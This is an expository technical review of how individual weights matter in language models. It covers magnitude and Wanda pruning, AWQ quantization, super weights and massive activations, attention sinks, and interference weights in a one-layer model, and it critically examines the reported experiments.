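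The cross terms that Wanda ignores also seem to matter more under heavy pruning. Liu and colleagues start with the weights Wanda keeps, then repeatedly change which weights to keep and their values to reduce the layer's full squared error. On Llama-2-7B, this lowered perplexity from 6.48 to 6.42 with half the weights deleted, but from 70.0 to 22.1 with 70% deleted.

### Rounding weights instead of deleting them

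Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights at low precision. At 3 bits, it rounds each weight to the nearest of eight values. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme in which each group of 128 weights shares a step size, equal to the group's largest magnitude divided by four. If the largest magnitude is 2, the step is 0.5. A weight of 0.6 then becomes 0.5 and a weight of 1.4 becomes 1.5, so both change by 0.1 despite their different sizes.

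Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of three OPT models but kept a few channels at the original 16-bit precision. A channel is all the weights that carry one input. They chose these channels by activation size, by weight norm, or at random.

| Perplexity | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 14.62 | 10.86 | 10.13 |
| All weights rounded to 3 bits | 119.00 | 23.54 | 46.04 |
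| 0.1% kept, largest activations | 25.03 | 11.58 | 10.51 |
| 0.1% kept, largest weights | 108.71 | 23.41 | 46.07 |
| 0.1% kept, random | 119.76 | 23.54 | 44.87 |
| 1% kept, largest activations | 16.91 | 11.39 | 10.43 |
| 1% kept, largest weights | 98.55 | 22.37 | 48.96 |
| 1% kept, random | 109.38 | 24.23 | 42.00 |

Keeping the 0.1% of channels with the largest activations removed most of the damage. Choosing channels by weight size was little better than choosing them at random, and in OPT-13B it was worse.

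Rounding changes large and small weights by similar amounts, and in a linear unit the effect of such a change depends on the input, not on the weight's size. The effect of deleting a weight depends on both, so the experiment is strong evidence about sensitivity to rounding but doesn't show that large weights are safe to delete.

Storing a few channels at a different precision is awkward for hardware, so Lin and colleagues recommend rescaling instead. Before rounding, they multiply an important channel's weights by a factor and divide its input by the same factor. The step size usually stays the same, so the smaller input reduces the effect of the rounding error. In OPT-6.7B, doubling the weights in 1% of the channels lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Quadrupling them helped slightly less, because the larger weights more often increased the step size for neighbouring weights.

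### How many small weights can go?

In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted the smallest weights from several language and image models in a single step, then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on particular tasks. They could typically delete 30% to 50% of the weights before performance fell sharply. They call this point essential sparsity and define it by a 1% drop from the intact model's performance. For BERT, an early language model, deleting 21.5% of the weights caused no drop on any of their tasks.

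The turning point depended more on the task than on the model's size. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, it came at about 60% for BERT but 40% for an OPT model with roughly ten times as many weights. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the contrast with the high perplexities above, since it lets the remaining weights adapt to a narrow task. Jaiswal and colleagues also report that the chat model Vicuna-7B kept its performance on multiple-choice exam questions after losing many small weights, without fine-tuning.

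Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, reached a less favourable conclusion, although several of the same researchers took part. They varied the difficulty of tasks, for example by giving the model fewer worked examples or more answer options. On easier tasks, roughly the smallest 10% to 15% of weights were dispensable. Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights with no drop in performance when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none. Deleting weights did more damage on harder tasks. They saw the same pattern when they chose the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT, but no clear pattern when they rounded weights instead of deleting them.

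Part of this trend may come from measuring damage as a fraction of the intact model's score. Suppose a model correctly answers 75% of two-option questions and 50% of four-option questions. If pruning reduces it to guessing, it loses a third of its score in the first case and half in the second, even though it has lost all its knowledge in both.

Their fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence that small weights matter. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, they compared freezing the small weights with deleting them and letting new ones grow during fine-tuning. The model did better with the frozen weights. On some simpler tasks, they could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights without reducing performance. The small weights' existing values were therefore useful, not just the freedom to adjust them. But the experiments delete many millions of weights together, so each one may still have very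 little effect.

More recently, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra, 2026) reported that models can still perform difficult tasks after this kind of pruning. The study removed 10% or 20% of the weights from two models that write out long chains of reasoning. Whether pruned by magnitude or with Wanda, Qwen3-8B generally matched or beat its intact version on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Some gains were as large as about 10 percentage points, but on AIME24, one of the tests, a gain of that size is only three of 30 questions.

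In the other model, s1.1-7B, the choice of score made a large difference. With 20% of the weights deleted and the longest reasoning allowed, the model solved 63.6% of the problems in a larger mathematics test after magnitude pruning and 81.1% after Wanda. Both methods deleted the same number of weights, so the gap came from which weights they deleted. Magnitude pruning probably did more damage because it removed small weights with large inputs, which Wanda would have kept.

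### Features after pruning

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study what pruning does inside a model. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many correspond to a recognizable pattern in the text. The researchers trained one autoencoder on the intact model and one on the pruned model, then counted the features that closely matched between the two.

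After Wanda deleted 30% of the weights in Gemma 2 2B, 79% of features survived, compared with only 21% after magnitude pruning deleted the same share. In Gemma 3 1B, 67% survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning. Rarely active features survived more often than common ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most common fifth did.

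These percentages may partly reflect the autoencoders' starting values. Two autoencoders trained on the same intact model from different random starting values shared less than 4% of their features. The much higher survival rates come from comparisons that use one fixed random seed as the reference. If both autoencoders began with the same values, some features may match because training changed them little. Rare features could be especially likely to match for this reason, since they receive fewer updates. Comparing autoencoders trained from different seeds on the intact and pruned models would test this.

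Preserving more features also didn't reliably mean better predictions. In Borobia and colleagues' table, magnitude outperformed Wanda on Gemma 3 when they deleted 20% to 40% of the weights, although they write that Wanda consistently did better. At 20%, perplexity (lower is better) was 94 with magnitude and 286 with Wanda, even though Wanda preserved more features.

They then removed features one at a time and found that features that survived pruning affected the model's output no more than features that were pruned. The largest difference was 1.2%. The test may be too insensitive to detect a difference, because it replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which misses about 37% of the variance in the intact Gemma 3. If they compared the result with the model's unaltered output, this error is present whichever feature they removed, and it could hide the feature's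 own effect.

### The text used for scoring

A weight's magnitude depends only on the model, but its Wanda score also depends on the text used to measure the inputs. The amount of text matters little. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.66 with a single passage and 7.26 with 128.

The kind of text used to measure the inputs seems to have a modest effect on perplexity when half the weights are removed. Sun and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both tested Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles, and their figures agree for the intact model and for magnitude pruning. For Wanda, Sun and colleagues measured the inputs on general web text and got a perplexity of 6.42, while Kong and colleagues used other Wikipedia articles and got 6.31.

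Neither test shows how pruning affects abilities that the scoring text doesn't exercise. If a channel is almost inactive in Wikipedia articles but very active in computer code, Wanda gives its weights low scores and may delete them, with little effect on perplexity in those articles. In the small matrix above, the weight of 0.1 has a score of 10 because its input reaches 60 and 80. If that input reached only 0.6 and 0.8 on other text, the score would be 0.1, and Wanda would delete the weight first.

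## Single weights whose removal ruins a language model

A weight with a large enough input can matter far more than its size suggests. The most extreme known examples are "super weights". *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that setting one of LLaMA-7B's nearly 7 billion weights to zero makes the model write gibberish, whereas deleting thousands of other large weights does little harm.

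### One weight against 7,000 others

| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight deleted | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other largest weights deleted | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight deleted, lost activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone can't explain its effect. Still, the super weight ranks among those 7,000, which are about one in a million of the model's weights, so magnitude pruning would keep it. The comparison shows that most of a model's largest weights are dispensable, but not that a small weight can be essential. The damage is even more concentrated than in the ResNets, where it came from a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

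Removing the super weight makes the model more likely to predict common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9%. On average over 500 prompts, the removal made "the" about twice as likely, full stops five times as likely and commas ten times as likely.

### How one weight reaches the whole model

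Every layer of a language model adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer's feed-forward block computes thousands of gated units, passes their activations through a matrix called the down-projection, and adds the result to the stream. Each weight in this matrix connects one gated unit to one channel of the stream. LLaMA-7B's super weight connects unit 7003 to channel 3968 in layer 2 (the third layer, because the numbering starts at 0).

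This gated unit has an unusually large activation on certain tokens, usually the first one in the text. The super weight multiplies this activation and adds the product to the channel. Later layers change this channel very little, so the huge value stays in the residual stream, available to all of them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described these huge values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The values can be 100,000 times larger than other activations. They found that massive activations stay nearly constant whatever the input and act as biases that the model needs. The outlier channels that matter for pruning are less extreme but occur at most token positions, while massive activations occur at only a few.

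Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why the gated unit's activation is so large. Each unit that produces massive activations in Llama 2 7B multiplies two weighted sums. The weights for the two sums point in nearly the same direction, and the activation function leaves the gate's sum almost unchanged, so the unit roughly squares a single weighted sum. If this sum is 20 on one token and 1 on another, the activations are about 400 and 1.

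The first token triggers the unit because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to every first token, which turns it towards the direction that activates the unit. In each of seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel this activation by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

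The super weight's influence therefore depends on many other weights. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dependence in Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation appears abruptly in one layer. The learned scale factors of the normalization step before that layer's feed-forward block amplify the first token much more than the others, and the block then amplifies it further.

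### Nudging a super weight

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3. The best factor for each of four models raised its average accuracy by 0.04 to 0.4 percentage points. They chose each factor using that same average accuracy, so gains this small may be due to chance.

Normalization is one reason to expect little benefit from a larger super weight. Before each block, the model divides a token's values by their root mean square. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, one with a value of 1,000 and the rest with a value of 1. Normalization reduces the 1,000 to 63.9, and no normalized value can exceed 64, the square root of 4,096. Doubling the large value to 2,000 raises its normalized value only to 63.97, while reducing it to 1 lowers its normalized value to 1. As with a saturated sigmoid unit, a change near the current value can have little effect even when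 removal has a large one.

### Finding super weights in one pass

Yu and colleagues locate a super weight by running the model on a single prompt and recording the largest input and the largest output of every down-projection. If one input and its weight are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly all of the output in that channel. When a layer's input and output both spike, the super weight is therefore the one connecting the input unit that spikes to the output channel that spikes. They delete this weight and repeat the search until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

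The paper lists between one and six super weights in each of nine models. Within each model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights write to a single channel. In Phi-3-mini, six weights connect two units to the same three channels. One of OLMo-7B's four super weights is in layer 24 of 32, which contradicts the paper's statement that super weights are always in an early layer. Two models fine-tuned to follow instructions had their super weights in the same places as the original models.

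A spike alone doesn't show that a weight is critical. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) applied the method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Every model had candidate super weights, but deleting them made only Qwen3-MoE incoherent. Some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts.

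The three critical weights in Qwen3-MoE were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had identified as the source of the model's massive activations. Wesel suspects that most mixture-of-experts models distribute computation too widely to depend on one weight, but did not train models to test this.

### Restoring the lost activation

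Deleting LLaMA-7B's super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%. To test whether the smaller activation explained the damage, Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, and they conclude that this recovered about 42% of the loss.

The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven test scores reported after the restoration look like a copying error. The HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, while the other five are far below the intact model's. On those five tests, the restoration recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. Perplexity fell from 1,211 to 721, which undoes only about 10% of the damage as measured by the loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

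Most of the damage therefore seems to come from something other than the loss of the massive activation. The super weight may write to the same channel on every token, including tokens without a massive activation. Restoring only the massive activation would not undo the smaller changes that removing the weight causes on those other tokens.

### Published weights and largest weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions on five models, for which they report using the published coordinates. On five others, they tried a simpler way of finding super weights and deleted the two down-projection weights with the largest magnitude. The table shows five of the ten results, measured as accuracy on four-option science questions, where guessing scores 25%.

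| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

Accuracy also collapsed to close to 25% in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The replication cites Yu and colleagues as the source of the three Llama 3 8B weights, but neither their paper's list nor Apple's summary of the paper, *The Super Weight*, includes that model. Deleting the largest weights had no measurable effect in the remaining three models either.

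OLMo-7B's accuracy fell much less than the rise in its perplexity would suggest. A model that can no longer write sensible text may still give the right answer a higher probability than three fixed alternatives. Wesel saw the same pattern with Qwen3-MoE, which stayed above chance on multiple-choice questions while its written answers were incoherent.

The unaffected models are strong evidence against using magnitude to find critical weights. Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B changed nothing, even though they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that not all language models have super weights, but their experiment can't establish this because they never searched the five unaffected models for activation spikes. These models may have super weights elsewhere. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is a close relative of Llama 3 8B, where deleting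 three weights was enough to ruin the model.

Subramanian and colleagues looked for spikes in OLMo-1B using 1,000 random passages from Wikipedia. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every passage, while the next most consistent position did so in 63%, so the locations of the spikes are a stable property of the model. However, the nine positions span layers 1 to 12, whereas both published super weights are in layer 1. Subramanian and colleagues did not delete the nine one at a time, so we don't know how many of them are essential to the model.

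### Important weights and trainable weights

If a few weights matter so much, training only those might be an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the science questions, keeping all other weights fixed.

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Weights or parameters trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Selected weights | 100 | 25.30% |
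| Selected weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Selected weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank update to the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

LoRA adds a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices, to each weight matrix, so it changes all the weights in a coordinated way. Training randomly chosen weights also helped, so neither the small number of weights nor their location in the down-projections explains the collapse. The test with random weights was run only once, but the gap of 38 percentage points is too large to dismiss easily as noise.

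It is less clear which weights were selected. The methods section and results table describe them as the largest by magnitude, but the limitations section says the training experiments used the spike coordinates from Yu and colleagues. That list has only two weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 trained weights must have come from the magnitude ranking. The methods section also says the OLMo weights to delete were chosen by magnitude, while the results attribute them to the published list. Both descriptions of the deletions could be true if the two lists overlap.

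The training results therefore compare large weights with random ones, and most of the large weights may not be individually important. Training the same large weights while holding the two published super weights fixed would show whether the collapse depends on those two.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which large weights produce large activations, then large gradients, then large updates. But they trained with AdamW, which divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size, so a large gradient doesn't by itself cause a large update. Training took about 420 steps, and their settings allowed a weight to move by roughly 0.04 at most. The selected weights, which averaged about 0.2, changed by 8% on average, or less than 0.02.

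Neighbouring weights were about 58 times smaller. If the random weights were about as small as these neighbours and moved by a similar amount, they changed by several times their original values, yet the model improved. The collapse may have happened because large weights tend to multiply large inputs, which amplify any change in the weight, but the experiment didn't measure this.

Training other weights can also repair much of the damage from removing a critical one. *Superweight Surgery*, a post on an online forum, describes an attempt to repair OLMo-1B after deleting one of its two super weights. The deletion raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. The author then trained an adjustment to all the weights that write to the same channel, using the intact model's predictions as the target. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the rise in loss.

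The adjustment spread the repair over tens of weights rather than simply restoring the old one, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model much worse. Optimal Brain Surgeon is based on the same distinction between the damage from deleting a weight and the damage that remains after other weights adjust. This super weight is among the most important in the model by the first measure, but much less important by the second.

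### Attention sinks and the origin of super weights

Massive activations usually occur on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of a head's attention even when they have little to do with the text. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can read, and many heads give most of it to the first token.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how an attention sink forms in Llama 2 7B. Attention averages information from several tokens, which makes the results less variable, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its result isn't averaged. Its unusual representation strongly activates unit 7890 in layer 1, whose incoming weights are exceptionally large, and this unit produces a huge value in channel 2533. After normalization in layer 2, the channel is 263 times the average size of the others, which causes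 many attention heads to attend to the first token.

Yu and colleagues list the weight from unit 7890 to channel 2533 as Llama 2 7B's super weight. Li and colleagues found the same weight while looking for the cause of attention sinks. When they prevented the token at position 10 from reading any earlier tokens, that token also became a sink. This supports the first step of their explanation, but they did not delete the super weight to test the later steps.

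Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they deleted super weights, even though the models no longer worked properly. In Qwen3-MoE, by contrast, Wesel found that deleting the three super weights reduced attention to the first token. Normalization may explain why sinks can persist. In the example with 4,096 channels, reducing the value of 1,000 by 75%, as deletion did to LLaMA-7B's massive activation, lowers the normalized value only from 63.9 to 62.0. An attention head that reads this channel would receive almost the same signal, but the other channels become almost four times as large after normalization, which could disrupt other computations.

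Redundancy may also protect an attention sink. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) ablated the three largest channels on the sink token of Pythia-410m, a small language model, partway through training. Removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

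Which channels carry massive activations seems to depend partly on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, shared none of their top three channels. In one run, the final top three had emerged by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Large individual weights can also appear early. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) describes an isolated weight that had reached about 1.0 by step 5,000 of training and grew to 1.2 by step 143,000. The paper calls it a super weight because of its size, but the harmless deletions in Qwen2.5-1.5B show that size alone doesn't establish that removing a weight would ruin the model.

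Weight decay limits how large massive activations become. McClendon and colleagues varied its strength in a model with 51 million weights and found that the peak activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. After the peak, the activation shrank while the weights writing to its channel kept growing, from an overall size of 10.8 to 11.5. The growth of a channel's weights therefore does not reliably predict even the activation they produce.

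Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-weight model with different settings to test whether models need massive activations. The sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
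| Normalization replaced by a tanh-like function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The last two versions predicted text at least as well as the standard model and still had attention sinks, but their largest activations were far smaller. Massive activations therefore come from a particular design and aren't necessary for good predictions or attention sinks. The experiment didn't include deleting single weights, so whether these versions also lack super weights remains untested.

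Some recent models use designs that reduce the need for sinks or suppress them directly. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention, while LongCat-Flash was trained with an extra loss term that discourages both sinks and massive activations.

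## Large weights with little effect in a one-layer language model

Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm, but the test couldn't show why, because a weight in a large model affects the output through many later layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a model with only one layer, where researchers can trace each connection's effect on the predicted word and on the loss. Some of the model's largest connections have almost no effect, and others make its predictions slightly worse.

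### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The model represents each token in the residual stream as a list of 256 numbers. Four attention heads and a block of 1,024 ReLU units add their outputs to this list. A final matrix turns the total into a score, or logit, for each of the 4,096 tokens that could come next. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability.

No single weight in this model connects one token to another. How much the token "IN" raises the logit of "E" depends on the 256 numbers that represent "IN" (e₁ to e₂₅₆) and the 256 weights with which the final matrix computes the logit of "E" (u₁ to u₂₅₆):

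virtual weight from "IN" to "E" = e₁u₁ + e₂u₂ + … + e₂₅₆u₂₅₆

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes virtual weights of this kind and treats the residual stream as a communication channel between the parts of a model. The calculation is the same as for Olden's score, and it is exact here because the direct path from token to logit has no activation function.

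The ReLU block is harder to describe this way because its units are not linear and many respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues replaced the block with a transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wider layer trained to reproduce the block's output with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Each feature has one set of weights that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it, so researchers can also calculate virtual weights to and from features.

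Writing out every virtual weight separately takes far more numbers than the original model has. The sources of these weights are 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions in the text, and the transcoder's 4,096 features.

| Virtual weights | Calculation | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
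| Tokens and positions to logits, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions to features, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, determining where each head attends | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |
| Total | | 331.4 |

The expanded version has about 115 times as many weights as the original model, which has about 2.9 million. The expanded version makes exactly the same predictions as the original if one adds back the part of the ReLU block's output that the transcoder does not reproduce.

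### Why a narrow stream creates unneeded weights

A list of 256 numbers has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another, but the model has to represent 4,096 tokens and many features. It can do so by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap creates virtual weights between unrelated tokens and features.

Suppose a network has to copy five features to its output through only two dimensions. Ideally, the virtual weight from each feature to itself would be 1, and the other 20 virtual weights would be 0. But at most two directions can be mutually perpendicular in two dimensions, so the best arrangement spaces the five directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. The virtual weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between them.

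| Connection | Number | Wanted weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature to itself | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A feature to its neighbours on the circle | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A feature to the two others | 10 | 0 | −0.81 |

Ten of the unneeded weights are almost as large as the needed ones. They don't affect the output when only one feature is active, because a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 sets all the unwanted outputs to zero. But if two non-neighbouring features are active together, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU sets to zero. The feature between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so it appears in the output even though it is inactive. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

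With more features, chance alone produces some large overlaps. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, but among 4,096 such directions, each one's largest overlap with another would be about 0.23. Someone who looks only at a token's largest virtual weights is therefore especially likely to find these chance overlaps.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained the same network twice from different random seeds, the needed weights were clearly positive both times, but the unneeded weights, which they call interference weights, were unrelated between the two networks.

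In this first model, needed and unneeded weights differed in size. In a second model, which compressed a more complicated pattern of connections between 128 features through 16 dimensions, their sizes overlapped, so no magnitude threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary, and finding a set-up that behaved this way took some searching.

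Turner and colleagues also note that interference can be defined either by comparing each weight with its ideal value in a network with enough dimensions or by testing whether removing the weight raises the loss. They use the second definition, which doesn't require knowing the ideal network, and count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, overlapping directions can reinforce the right signal instead of adding noise. For example, if two features usually occur together, a positive weight from one to the other adds evidence that is usually correct. One therefore has to measure the effect of an unexpected virtual weight to know whether it is useful.

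### A vote for "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in its training text. After "IN", it correctly predicts "E", but none of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the ReLU block to "ATION", which would produce ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation to which all three paths give a fairly high score.

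The largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues see no reason why this weight would be large if training had adjusted the virtual weights directly.

Training does little to reduce such a weight, because the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals the token's predicted probability. If other paths keep the probability of "utions" after "IN" at one in a million, the slope is also one in a million. Training also can't change this virtual weight without changing others, because it can only adjust the 256 numbers for "IN", which affect the logits of all 4,096 tokens, or the 256 numbers for "utions", which affect its logit after every other token.

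### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure the effectiveness and helpfulness of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they ablate the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

For effectiveness, they start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token and a the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits. The divergence between the predictions with and without the weight is

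KL = E_p[a] + ln E_p[e⁻ᵃ] ≈ ½ Var_p(a)

where E_p and Var_p are the mean and variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The variance appears because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Averaging over a large body of text gives

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

This is a score based on Fisher information. For a virtual weight w that feeds a single logit, it becomes

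effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the target token. A token like "IN" has an activation of 1 where it occurs and 0 elsewhere.

| | Weight of 5, token probability 0.000001 | Weight of 0.5, token probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 25 | 0.25 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.000001 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness where the source is active | 0.0000125 nats | 0.026 nats |

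The weight of 0.5 is a tenth the size of the larger one but has 2,100 times the effect. Multiplying a connection's effect by the share of positions where its source token occurs gives its effectiveness over the whole text. A connection from a rare token therefore has low effectiveness even if it has a large effect when that token appears.

The formula has the same form as hw²/2, the saliency in its ancestor Optimal Brain Damage. Unlike Wanda's score, it also accounts for the probability of the token each weight feeds. All the weights from "IN" carry the same input, so Wanda would rank them by magnitude. Magnitude was a fairly good guide among such weights in LLaMA-7B, but it can fail here because some of these weights feed tokens with a real chance of coming next and others feed tokens with almost none.

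Like saliency, effectiveness is an estimate for small changes. For the weight of 5 in the table, the exact divergence is about 0.000004 nats, a third of the estimate. For a weight of −5 onto the same token, it is about 0.00014 nats, 11 times the estimate. The estimate is too low in the second case because the formula uses the token's probability with the weight in place, and removing the weight would make the token almost 150 times as probable. Turner and colleagues partly avoid this problem for weights that feed features by recomputing the feature's activation without the weight, which reveals weights that keep a feature inactive.

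For a weight that feeds a single logit, they calculate helpfulness exactly. Where the source is active, removing the weight changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw if the target token comes next

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) if it doesn't

The weight of 0.5 raises the model's probability for the token from about 21% to 30%. This lowers the average loss by 0.024 nats if the token actually follows 30% of the time, but raises it by 0.026 nats if the token follows 20% of the time. The break-even point is about 25%. A positive weight onto a token that never follows, like "utions", always raises the loss, but if the model gives that token a probability of one in a million, the increase is at most a millionth of a nat each time.

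If the model's probabilities were exactly right in every context, the average change in loss would equal the KL divergence, which is never negative, so no weight onto a logit could be harmful. A harmful weight onto a logit is therefore a sign that the model overestimates or underestimates some token's probability in the contexts where the weight is active.

### Large weights that help, harm or cancel

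The magnitude of the weights from "IN" to the logits is only weakly related to their helpfulness. The weight to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sort the weights by effectiveness, "T" and "E" come first, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capitals.

The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the maximum. Because all these weights have the same input, most of the variation in their effect must come from the probabilities of the tokens they feed.

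For other sources, weight magnitude is a good guide to effect. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". The largest weights are also very helpful, and re-sorting them by effectiveness hardly changes the top of the list.

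A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages falls in between. Its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some of the most harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones. Effectiveness can't separate helpful weights from harmful ones because it measures only the size of a weight's effect on the predictions.

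Large weights can also cancel one another. Another feature is active on line breaks, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code. A token's position has little effect on this feature, although its largest positive weights come from positions and suggest that it detects them. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and this contribution nearly cancels the direct one. When the direct contribution rises by 1, the one through attention falls by about 0.99. Their sum is roughly constant and supplies at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

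Attention to surrounding code pushes the feature towards activation on both line breaks and other whitespace, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it off on those tokens. The line-break token has only a small positive weight. A list of the largest positive weights would miss this mechanism, while ranking by effectiveness puts the whitespace and line-break weights at the top.

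To see whether these patterns hold across the model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six groups and measured how helpful each was on a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, some of those in the middle were helpful and others harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, but there was no such consistent gap in magnitude.

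### How many virtual weights does the model need?

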